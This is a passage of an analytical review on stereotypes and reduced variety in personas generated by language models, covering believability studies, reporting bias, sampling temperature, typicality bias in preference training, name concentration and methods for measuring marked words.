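| Stereotypicality | Generated | −0.305 | 0.03 |
| Likability | No clear difference | −0.052 | 0.71 |
| Relatability | No clear difference | −0.025 | 0.85 |
| Believability | No clear difference | 0.006 | 0.96 |

Readers found the generated personas clearer, more consistent, more positive and more stereotypical than the human-written ones, but no more believable. The effect sizes for recognising who wrote the personas were about 0.4.

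Of the five differences, the one in stereotypicality has the weakest statistical support. Lazik and colleagues ran ten tests, counting the two about authorship, and do not mention correcting for multiple tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten p-values would fall below 0.05 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here. Stereotypicality is the only one of the five differences that would not pass this stricter threshold. Some separate support for it comes from two members of the research team, who assessed the generated personas before the survey and judged all ten to be stereotypical. They also noticed that many of the characters spent their free time on much the same things as their work.

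The results also may not apply to other personas. The test treats the 54 readers as a sample of possible readers, but they all read the same 20 texts. Adding readers would make the comparison of these 20 personas more precise, but researchers would need many more personas to show what GPT-4o or human writers usually produce.

### Stereotypes as a sign of a real person and of a machine

The readers' comments help to explain how a set of personas can seem more stereotypical without seeming less believable. Some readers took a stereotype as a sign that a persona was realistic. One wrote that a persona who gardened and feared technology could have been based on a real person of that age. Another thought that a character called Anne, who would not use a smartphone, was consistent with older people. Unusual traits caused doubt. A reader of a human-written persona objected that nobody had played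 the mobile game Pokémon Go since about 2016, and could not decide who had written the persona.

Other readers took stereotypes as a sign that a machine had written a profile. One correctly guessed that an AI had written about an IT worker in his twenties who built computers and played games, remarking that such people are very common but that an AI could easily come up with one. The same reader correctly decided that a human had written about Chris, a ten-year-old boy who loves birds, because an AI would have chosen a more ordinary interest. Another reader wrongly attributed a human-written profile to a machine because it was believable but "too stereotypical to be human crafted".

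These readers may agree about whether the people described are believable. A reader can think that an IT worker who plays games could exist and still suspect that a machine described him, and the stereotype can contribute to both judgments. The comments are better evidence about who readers thought wrote the profiles than about whether the people seemed real, because readers had to explain their decision about authorship. Lazik and colleagues do not say how many readers reasoned in each way, so the comments show that both reactions occur but not which is more common.

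Some stereotyped details did make a character seem less real. One reader did not believe in a man whose hobby was reading biographies of successful business leaders. The detail fits the stereotype of an executive, and the reader found the whole description generic. Readers also complained about characters without flaws. One called a generated persona "too perfect" and contrasted it with a gardener who had a bad back. Readers tended to treat weaknesses, worries and strong feelings as signs of a human author.

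### Why equal believability does not settle the matter

The ratings don't rule out an effect of stereotypes on believability, because the two sets of personas also differed in many other ways.

| | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 10 to 72, average 51 | 27 to 50, average 36 |
| Gender | 7 men, 2 women, 1 non-binary person | 5 men, 5 women |
| Occupations | Included retirees, an artist, a firefighter, a gardener and a school pupil | All office jobs in technology, business or management |
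| Average length | 261 words | 191 words |

Readers were therefore partly comparing pensioners and firefighters with marketers and data analysts. The human-written profiles also contained stereotypes, such as the retired secretary who leaves technology to her husband. The writing style differed too. Several readers complained that the generated texts had a robotic tone and used words such as "honed".

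These differences can cancel out. The gap in average believability between the two sets is roughly

gap in believability = b × (gap in stereotypicality) + effect of all other differences

where *b* is the change in believability for each additional point of stereotypicality. Suppose, with invented figures, that the generated personas are 0.4 points more stereotypical and that *b* is 0.5. Stereotypes then make them 0.2 points more believable. If their robotic wording and lack of flaws cost them 0.2 points, the two sets end up equal. But if *b* is −0.5, stereotypes cost them 0.2 points, and their greater clarity and consistency could make up for it. A gap of zero is compatible with stereotypes that help, harm or do nothing.

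The 54 readers each rated 20 personas, giving 1,080 pairs of stereotypicality and believability ratings. Analyzing these pairs could show whether the same reader finds the more stereotypical personas more believable, which the averages do not show. Lazik and colleagues do not report this analysis. It would test the relationship directly, though differences in age, occupation and style between personas could also explain the result.

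### Raters who saw few stereotypes

An earlier study, *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models* (Salminen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), came to a different conclusion about stereotypes. It used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to generate 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Four of the researchers rated about 120 personas each. Five outside public health experts, who did not know that a machine had written the personas, rated a sample of 30.

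Both groups found the personas believable, consistent and not very stereotypical. The outside experts saw more stereotypes than the team did, but their average rating for stereotyping was only 2.98 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is the midpoint.

The experts' comments suggest they used "stereotypical" in different senses. One persona, Yvette Patel, was a single schoolteacher whose anxiety had led to an opioid addiction. One expert called her the opposite of stereotypical. Another gave her a high stereotypicality score because the description seemed like fiction, which is closer to a complaint about believability. A third thought her story fitted addiction to benzodiazepines, which doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety, better than addiction to opioids. Her profile could therefore be unusual and still mislead a designer about the people it represents.

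When the experts found a persona hard to believe, they usually pointed to details that did not fit together, much as Busselle and Bilandzic would predict. One persona, Natalia Thompson, had adopted a baby but suffered from postpartum depression, which two experts associated only with giving birth. Another went from winning at a charity casino night to a full gambling addiction, which one expert found extreme for a schoolteacher. An expert also doubted that teachers and social workers could afford a shopping addiction.

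Salminen and colleagues' results differ from Lazik and colleagues' partly because the two studies measured stereotyping differently. Salminen and colleagues had no human-written personas, so their raters judged each generated persona on its own. Lazik and colleagues reported that generated personas were more stereotypical than ten particular human-written ones. Both results can be true, because a persona can score below the midpoint of the scale and still be more stereotypical than one a person would have written.

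The subject matter probably contributed as well. A persona with an addiction has a serious problem, and GPT-4 often gave that problem to a diligent accountant or a devoted teacher, which goes against common ideas about addicts. GPT-4o was not asked to write about addiction, and it produced marketers who read about marketing. Readers' expectations also differed. Lazik and colleagues asked their readers to identify which texts were machine-written, so readers who associate machines with stereotypes had a reason to look for them.

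Rating personas one at a time also hides patterns across the set, as with the hundred copies of Ingrid. Salminen and colleagues found that GPT-4 produced exactly as many men as women when the prompt left gender open, and the full set included 201 different jobs. But the men were more likely to be construction workers or software developers, and the women to be nurses or event planners. A tool that infers nationality from names classified 86% of the personas as American, though the prompts didn't mention a country.

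### Studies that found no difference from human work

In *Generating personas using LLMs and assessing their viability*, Schuller and colleagues (2024) had 11 participants assess 16 personas each. They reported that participants could not distinguish generated personas from those written by experts, and that the two kinds were similar in quality.

Lazik and colleagues object that failing to find a difference among 11 people does not prove that there is none. In their own study, readers recognised human-written personas with an effect size of 0.405. With 11 readers and the same kind of test, an effect of that size would typically give a Z of 0.405 × √11, or about 1.3. A result usually needs a Z of at least 1.96 to count as significant, so a study that small would miss such a difference more often than it found it.

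Better prompts may also have made Schuller and colleagues' personas harder to recognise as generated. Their prompts took account of the product and its stakeholders. Lazik and colleagues deliberately used a minimal prompt and acknowledge that this may explain the robotic tone of their personas.

*Exploring the Feasibility of Generative AI in Persona Research* (2025), from the University of Maribor in Slovenia, removed one source of confusion by comparing personas with the same role. For each of six roles relevant to childhood obesity, an expert panel wrote one version, and Google's Bard, ChatGPT 3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 produced the others. This range of models is unusual, since Amin and colleagues found that 86% of the articles in their review used only OpenAI's GPT models. A group of 63 people, mostly health professionals, rated the first three roles in the table below, and 64 people, mostly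 from education, rated the other three. None of them knew who had written which version. The table shows average credibility ratings out of 7.

| Role | Experts | Bard | ChatGPT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 4.90 | 5.14 | 5.12 | 5.48 |
| Child patient | 5.31 | 5.68 | 5.29 | 5.71 |
| Paediatrician | 5.66 | 5.27 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| School principal | 5.41 | 5.50 | 5.28 | 5.34 |
| Student | 4.88 | 4.77 | 5.56 | 5.57 |
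| Teacher | 5.58 | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.38 |

The experts' version was the most credible of the four for the paediatrician and the least credible for the dietitian. No model was consistently better or worse than the experts. People who knew these roles from their own work evidently did not generally find the machine-written versions less real.

Some of the detailed results are unreliable, however. The study reports highly significant differences for the child patient and the principal, but its calculations appear to count 1,000 random resamples of the data as new ratings. For the principal, 64 people each rated four versions, which makes 256 sets of ratings, but the published figures imply 256,256. The credibility score is also weak because, after the researchers dropped a statement about a photograph, ratings of the remaining statements were hardly consistent with each other for at least one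 generated version (a reliability of 0.15, where 1 is perfect).

Here too, the writing differed even though the role was the same. The researchers suggest that the experts' versions scored lower on clarity and likability because no native English speakers had worked on them. The study supports the finding that generated personas can be as believable as human-written ones. It did not measure how stereotypical the personas were, so it cannot show whether stereotypes are part of the reason.

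### Misleading signs of a human author

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions of the kind found in dating, job and home-rental profiles were written by a human or generated. Participants could not reliably tell the difference. They tended to attribute a text to a human if it used "I" or contractions such as "I'm", or discussed family, but these features were poor guides. Jakesch and colleagues then used the participants' habits to select generated texts that people judged to be human more often than the human-written ones.

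The readers in Lazik and colleagues' study relied on equally uncertain signs. Some thought grammatical errors suggested a human writer, while others thought they suggested a machine. One reader, who considered unnecessary details typical of AI, attributed a generated persona to a human because it had none. Another was sure that a human had written the generated persona Nancy Jackson because of her passion for travel and cultural diversity.

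Even so, these readers did better than chance, perhaps because they saw ten texts from the same model in one sitting. One of them noticed repeated phrases such as "Outside of her professional life". A design team with a single persona couldn't spot such repetition. Newer models may also have dropped the phrases that made GPT-4o's texts recognizable, so readers may not do as well with profiles written today.

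Stereotypes are a similarly unreliable sign of authorship, because people write them too. They could still affect ratings in any study that tells readers AI may have written the profiles. A reader who attributes a stereotyped profile to a machine may become more critical of the person it describes. To find out whether a profile is believable in ordinary use, researchers would have to ask readers who are not trying to tell whether AI wrote it.

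### Testing stereotypicality on its own

None of these four persona studies varied stereotypicality while keeping style and length the same. Shapiro and Chock's experiments with typical and atypical details came closer, but they used a soap opera and a news story. The same method would work with profiles. For example, the first Ingrid's profile could include either of these sentences, which are both twelve words long:

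> She has no smartphone because she worries about pressing the wrong thing.

> She has the newest smartphone because she likes trying out new things.

A difference in ratings might still arise because one sentence is more vivid, or because worry makes any character more sympathetic. The experimenters could deal with this by putting the same sentences, with "he" for "she", into a profile of Jonas, a programmer of 28. The smartphone that contradicts the stereotype of Ingrid's group fits the stereotype of his. If B stands for the average believability rating, the effect of stereotypicality is

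½ × [B(Ingrid, no phone) − B(Ingrid, newest phone) + B(Jonas, newest phone) − B(Jonas, no phone)]

Suppose, with invented ratings, that Ingrid scores 5.6 without a phone and 5.2 with the newest one, while Jonas scores 5.8 with the newest phone and 5.0 without one. The effect is the average of the two differences, ½ × (0.4 + 0.8), or 0.6 points. Each sentence fits the stereotype for one person and goes against it for the other, so if readers generally rate one sentence or one person higher, that advantage cancels out.

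A real experiment would need many such pairs, covering different groups and traits, so that the result didn't depend on smartphones alone. It could also include versions without the "because" clause, to test whether a reason makes an unexpected trait easier to believe. Each reader should see only one version of a character, since seeing both would reveal the experiment's purpose. Separate readers should answer the questions about authorship, so that suspecting a machine wrote the description doesn't affect how real the person seems.

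## How a language model comes to write the stereotype

When Lazik and colleagues gave GPT-4o a deliberately minimal prompt, it produced ten office workers between the ages of 27 and 50. A model can produce a set this narrow even when nobody asks for a stereotype. This happens partly because of what people write about one another and partly because of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

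### What people bother to write down

Text is an unreliable record of how common things are, because writers leave out what readers already know. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this problem, known as reporting bias, in 2013. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats two of their examples: web pages seldom mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, which are probably more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects reporting bias with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers give as much information as a conversation needs and no more.

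Early language models exaggerated this bias, but by 2022 the largest ones had overcome some of it. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found this in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* when they asked models such as GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects.

Descriptions of people probably have the same fault. Someone describing a retired secretary is more likely to mention her roses than her electricity bill, because everyone has bills. Writers therefore over-report the traits that set a group apart, which are also the traits that come to mind too easily in Bordalo and colleagues' model. But reporting bias can also work against a stereotype. A writer may mention a nurse's gender only if the nurse is a man. Experiments with colours cannot show which effect is stronger in descriptions of people.

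*How far can bias go?* (2024) studied gender bias about jobs in OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The researchers searched that text for 220 occupations, counted the gendered words in the same sentences, and compared the counts with the genders in the model's answers. The base model (the model before any post-training) amplified the bias in its training text, according to a summary by Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026).

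But frequency in text cannot be the whole explanation. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 one-word tasks such as "Name a tree." Oak made up 95% of the models' answers, compared with 31% of first answers in an older study of American students. Among the answers models gave to each task, the most popular was also the most common word in written text in only 14 of the 96 tasks. If the models had chosen among those answers in proportion to word frequency, the most popular one would have received 12% of the answers on average, but it received 63%.

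### What a short prompt leaves open

Most persona prompts contain few facts about the person. If a prompt gives only an age, a sex and an ethnicity, the model has to fill in the job, hobbies, home and worries from what it associates with those three facts. This does not necessarily distort a set of profiles. If half of all retired secretaries garden and the model makes half of them gardeners, the set is accurate on that point. It becomes inaccurate if the model has learned the wrong proportion or writes the most likely trait nearly every time.

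*Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found the second problem on a large scale. Four models wrote more than 1.5 million profiles of people in 41 occupations. With DeepSeek and Mistral, every profile for a typical occupation had the same gender. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which for two genders is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where *p* is the share of women. It is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The models' averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.30, compared with 0.66 in US labour statistics.

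In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the model's output was the opposite of the real one. Google's Gemini made 85% of software developers women, although the actual share is 20%. A set of profiles can therefore contradict a stereotype and still have too little variety.

Models also infer demographic traits from facts that are not demographic. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models create people from answers to a personality questionnaire. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest score for psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and disregard for convention, the models produced more progressives and more people in creative jobs.

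A model may write the stereotype even when it has the right figures. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that post-trained models can state how common different answers are but cannot reproduce those proportions when they give one answer at a time. Such a model might correctly report that half of retired secretaries garden, yet make almost every retired secretary it describes a gardener.

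### One probable detail after another

A model writes a profile from beginning to end, and each detail changes the probabilities of the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives Ingrid a garden with probability 0.6. Once she has a garden, the probability that she has no smartphone is 0.8. Once she has a garden and no smartphone, the probability that her son fills in her forms is 0.9. If the program draws each detail at random according to these probabilities, the share of Ingrids with all three is

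0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43

This adds no error of its own. If the probabilities match the real population, 43% of real retired secretaries fit the description too.

Many programs, however, use a setting called temperature to favour the more probable words. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31, an 80/20 choice becomes 94/6, and a 90/10 choice becomes 99/1. The share of Ingrids with all three stereotyped traits then rises from 43% to 64%. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely word, so every Ingrid has all three.

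The same process makes the profile consistent. Each new detail is one that often appears with the earlier ones, so few of them clash, and readers usually doubt a character because details clash. This may be partly why Lazik and colleagues' readers found the generated personas so consistent.

Temperature does not explain Parikh's results, though. Parikh requested a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 95% of the answers were still "oak". In most current models, training has concentrated the probabilities before the program draws a word.

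### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who compare answers during post-training have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text apart from its quality. They base this partly on research into processing fluency. They write the score that these raters' choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

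Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer to it, and r_true is the answer's real quality. The term p_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives to the answer, a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α (alpha) is the strength of the raters' bias, and ε (epsilon) is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Developers then adjust the model to score highly without moving too far from the base model. In a standard method, they look for the model *p* that maximises

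average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β (beta) sets the penalty for moving. This problem has a known solution:

p\*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now substitute the raters' score for *r*. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log p_ref), which is the same as p_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise is equal for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. The result is

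p\*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If raters have any bias towards typical text, γ (gamma) is greater than 1, and the outputs that were already most probable under the base model become more probable. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that the change is now part of the model.

Suppose the base model gives Ingrid a garden 60% of the time and a rowing club 40% of the time, and raters consider the two versions equally good. The quality term then cancels as well. If α is five times β, γ is 6, and the garden's new share is

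0.6⁶ / (0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶) = 0.0467 / (0.0467 + 0.0041) = 0.92

A 60/40 split has become about 92/8, although no rater thought the rowing club made a worse profile. The bias matters most when many answers are equally good, and a request for an invented person has almost unlimited good answers.

### How strong the preference is

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also got the higher helpfulness rating. They then repeated the analysis on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

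| Base model used to measure typicality | α, pairs with equal correctness | α, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The standard errors are 0.07 for the matched pairs and 0.05 for all pairs, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Among the matched pairs, being one standard deviation more typical raised the odds of getting the higher rating by 42% to 47%.

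Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They did not hold quality constant in this check, and one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a rambling one with the same facts, so some of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

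A larger problem arises in moving from these estimates to the 92/8 example. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is a sum over all its tokens, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of the same length is

γ = 1 + α / (nβ)

where *n* is the number of tokens. Take α = 0.57 and, for illustration, β = 0.1. A one-token answer has a γ of 6.7, but a 200-token profile has a γ of only 1.03, which would turn a 60/40 split into 60.3/39.7. The estimates support the direction of the effect without showing that it is anywhere near as strong as the example in a full profile.

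They also do not concern stereotypes directly. HelpSteer's prompts are general requests to an assistant, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether raters favour the more stereotyped of two equally good descriptions of a person. The first description of Ingrid is probably more typical text than the second, so the bias should favour it, but this is an inference.

### Which stage of training narrows the output

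If raters' preferences were the main cause, models should lose most of their variety when developers train them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and often uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). A final stage of reinforcement learning may reward the model for solving tasks that a computer can check.

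Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much diversity OLMo 3's answers lost at each stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task, including summaries, stories and questions about values, and calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

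| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that had it. The size of the loss varied with the example answers. Think learned from the answers of two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. Instruct also started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its 38% loss is what remained of a larger loss after some recovery. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but was much weaker. Its variants solved 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

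Other measurements also show most of the change happening during supervised fine-tuning. Parikh found that, in a larger OLMo model, the share of answers matching the most common answer of the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, then only to 58% with DPO. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two model families write very short stories at each stage of training. They used a base model from the other family to measure the stories' surprisal per token, or how unpredictable the text was. Surprisal fell by 9% in one family and 25% in the other after supervised fine-tuning, and did not fall further after DPO.

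The evidence is mixed. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite a study that found the opposite, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

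These results weaken but do not refute the claim that raters' preferences are the main cause. Most of the OLMo 3 preference pairs did not come from people, so they are a poor test of a human bias. Human preferences may also influence a model before its preference training. Instruct's example answers came partly from GPT-4, which had already had preference training, and a model that imitates those answers can pick up the bias without seeing any comparisons.

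Replacing human raters with models may weaken the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini also used each version of their models to judge pairs of stories. When they asked which story was better, training hardly increased the models' preference for predictable ones. On the pairs that differed most, the data are consistent with an increase of at most about 5 percentage points. However, their models were small, and GPT-4's judgments in UltraFeedback leaned towards typical text.

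Parikh's results also allow a closer check of the formula. Raising the base model's probabilities to a power makes its most likely answers more dominant but leaves their order unchanged. In 56% to 68% of the 96 tasks, the base models already ranked the answer that became standard above the other popular ones, compared with 17% expected by chance. Supervised fine-tuning did not increase that percentage. In the larger OLMo model, it mainly moved more probability to the answer that was already most likely. The formula predicts this pattern, but it appeared at a stage without preference comparisons, so sharpened output is not by itself evidence of typicality bias.

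The formula cannot explain why models favour some answers that the base model almost never gives, because raising probabilities to a power cannot make one near zero the largest. When Parikh asked models to "pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The larger OLMo base model never gave that answer in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, and the later training stages reduced it to 2%.

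### Elara, Elias and Leo

Characters' names show how far this concentration can go. In a study from November 2026, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five pictured items in a fixed order. To measure repetition, they calculated the probability that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name:

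collision probability = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where cᵢ is the number of characters with name *i* and N is the total number of named characters. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, the probability is (20 × 19) / (100 × 99), or 3.8%.

With no instructions about names, the average was 7.3%, but models differed widely, with 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, and 18.8% for Gemini Flash Lite. A model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Letting a model reason before it wrote did not help.

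Popularity among real people does not explain these choices. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the names with birth and population registers. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register. In French, Leo is the most common name in both, but 16.6% of the generated characters have it, compared with 0.7% of the people in the register.

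When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, collisions involving those names almost disappeared, but new names began to repeat. One model called 44 characters Hemlock. The share of English characters with a name from the US register fell from 52% to 20%, because the models used invented names instead. Telling models to avoid clichéd names made no clear difference. The collision probability fell to 0.4% with a method that had the model propose several sets of names, kept a running count across all the stories, and rejected names the model had used too often.

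The ban fails because removing the most likely option only rescales the probabilities of the others, which can be just as uneven. Parikh found that when models did not name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were "mustard". Similarly, if a prompt forbids Ingrid's roses, the model might write a hundred profiles of women who knit.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of the names. They asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story" and found that 88% contained at least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse and keeper. Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in these stories, compared with 2.7 times in a collection of recent novels and 4 in fiction from OLMo 3's original training text. In the stories used for post-training, it appeared 53 times per million words, still far less often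 than in the output. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words.

The words were more concentrated in the later training data, appearing in 3% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8% for DPO and 11% for reinforcement learning. A small number of examples seems to have had a very large effect. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so towards a few inoffensive ones, but they have not tested this.

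The details also appear together. Almost half of the stories contained a name, a job and a place all from the same list of 61 words. A model can repeat an invented person like this without any social belief behind it, since a lighthouse keeper called Elias is not a stereotype of any real group. But if the repeated details are a job, a sex and a fear of computers, the same repetition misrepresents real people.

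### Gender from one stage to the next

Gadhia and colleagues tracked a demographic stereotype through the stages of OLMo 3. They chose 15 occupations and had four versions of the model write 9,600 short life stories of people whose gender the prompt didn't specify. Another model then identified each person's gender from names, pronouns and titles.

Every stage of post-training made women more common. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 takes a job from 30% women to 57%. If post-training had only sharpened the base model's tendencies, jobs that it usually gave to men would have become even more male, and a job with 30% women would have fallen to 16% with γ = 2.

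The differences between jobs remained. The odds that a secretary was a woman were 8.21 times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist. If half of the base model's artists were women, the increase would raise that share to 76%, but the share of women among carpenters would rise only from 0.6% to about 2%. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found the same combination in GPT-4o's stories, which had too many women overall but still placed jobs in much the same order from male to female as society does. GPT-2 XL, which predates this kind of training, did not favour women, so the researchers suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias produced the change.

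The fine-tuning examples do not obviously explain the shift. Gadhia and colleagues found that the examples contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and that most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

Other comparisons also suggest that group associations form early in training and persist. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise of models' answers to prompts describing people from different demographic groups. Post-training generally raised the scores but barely changed how the groups ranked. *StereoTales* (2026) found many of the same stereotyped associations in stories from different companies' models, and more capable models did not produce fewer of them. *StereoTales* suggests that shared training text and similar post-training are the likely reasons.

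Researchers have traced a stereotype about gender and jobs from the training text into the base model and through post-training. They have not done the same for hobbies, fears or attitudes to technology, which make up most of Ingrid's profile. Those traits may follow the sharpening pattern more closely, because developers have less reason to correct them.

Post-training also changed variety differently for men and women. For another 9,600 stories, Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender in the prompt. Stories about men were more varied in meaning than the base model's after every stage of post-training, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were 0.27 standard deviations more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but showed no clear gain over the base model after the later stages. Karouzos and colleagues found large losses of variety in the same model family, but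 on other tasks and with different prompts. A model's overall loss of variety is therefore a poor guide to how varied its descriptions of a particular group will be.

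## How stereotypes in generated descriptions are measured, and what was found

Readers' ratings are an uncertain way to find stereotypes, because people disagree about what counts as one. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, add that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Believability may therefore be least useful as a test when readers know least about the group. Other measures compare the texts themselves, and most require many descriptions of each group, because one profile of a secretary who gardens does not establish a pattern.

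### Words that set a group apart

Linguists call a form marked if it carries an extra sign, such as the -s in English plurals. The idea also applies to descriptions of people. American texts, for example, often mention that someone is Black but leave a White person's race unstated. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) used markedness to look for stereotypes without listing them in advance. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write 2,700 personas for 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and looked for words that were significantly more frequent in the descriptions of other groups.

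A simple ratio of frequencies would favour rare words. If "dahlia" appears four times in descriptions of retired secretaries and never in descriptions of programmers, the ratio is infinite, although a single keen gardener could account for it. The method therefore adds a prior, which is a set of word counts from a larger collection of texts. Let *a* be a word's count in a group's texts plus its count in the prior, and let *n* be the total number of words in both. The score for the difference between groups 1 and 2 is

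z = [log(a₁ / (n₁ − a₁)) − log(a₂ / (n₂ − a₂))] / √(1/a₁ + 1/a₂)

The numerator is the log-odds ratio, which compares the odds of drawing this word at random from each group's texts. The denominator estimates how much that ratio would vary by chance. Researchers usually call a word distinctive if its score is above 1.96, because a normally distributed score would be further than that from zero by chance only 5% of the time.

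Suppose there are 10,000 words about secretaries and 10,000 about programmers, and the prior is the two sets combined. "Garden" appears 40 times for the secretaries and 10 times for the programmers, so a₁ is 40 + 50 = 90, a₂ is 10 + 50 = 60, and both values of *n* are 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000. The score for "garden" is 0.406 / 0.167, or 2.4, so it counts as distinctive, while "dahlia" scores only 1.1.

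For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass the threshold against both the White personas and the men. The words that passed for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped". "Vibrant" and "curvaceous" distinguished Latina women, and "strength" and "resilience" distinguished Black women. Descriptions of non-binary people focused on gender itself, with words such as "identity", "norms" and "expectations". In GPT-4's descriptions, one White man had pale skin that reddened in the sun, while an Asian woman's eyes held "the stories and secrets of my ancestry".

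These results are now history, since developers have replaced both models, but newer models still produce stereotyped associations, as *StereoTales* found.

Marked words are more common in one group than in another but may be rare in both, like the traits that come to mind first in Bordalo and colleagues' model. They may also reflect real differences. For example, a faithful set of profiles would probably mention headscarves more often for Middle Eastern women than for White men. Researchers cannot use the score to tell a real difference from an exaggerated one unless they also know how large the real difference is. The score also counts every use of a word as separate evidence, so one profile that repeats "farm" eight times counts as much as eight profiles that each mention a farm once.

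### Why praise passes a sentiment check

The generated personas were very positive in tone. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, as scored by a standard sentiment program. None of the main marked words had a negative score, and their average was 0.05, close to neutral.

A sentiment check is designed to catch hostile language, so it misses the stereotype in "a strong, resilient Black woman." The stereotype shows up only when someone compares groups and finds that the model calls Black women resilient far more often than White men, and a program that scores one text at a time doesn't make that comparison. Similarly, "petite" is a harmless word for one woman but becomes a stereotype when a model routinely applies it to Asian women.

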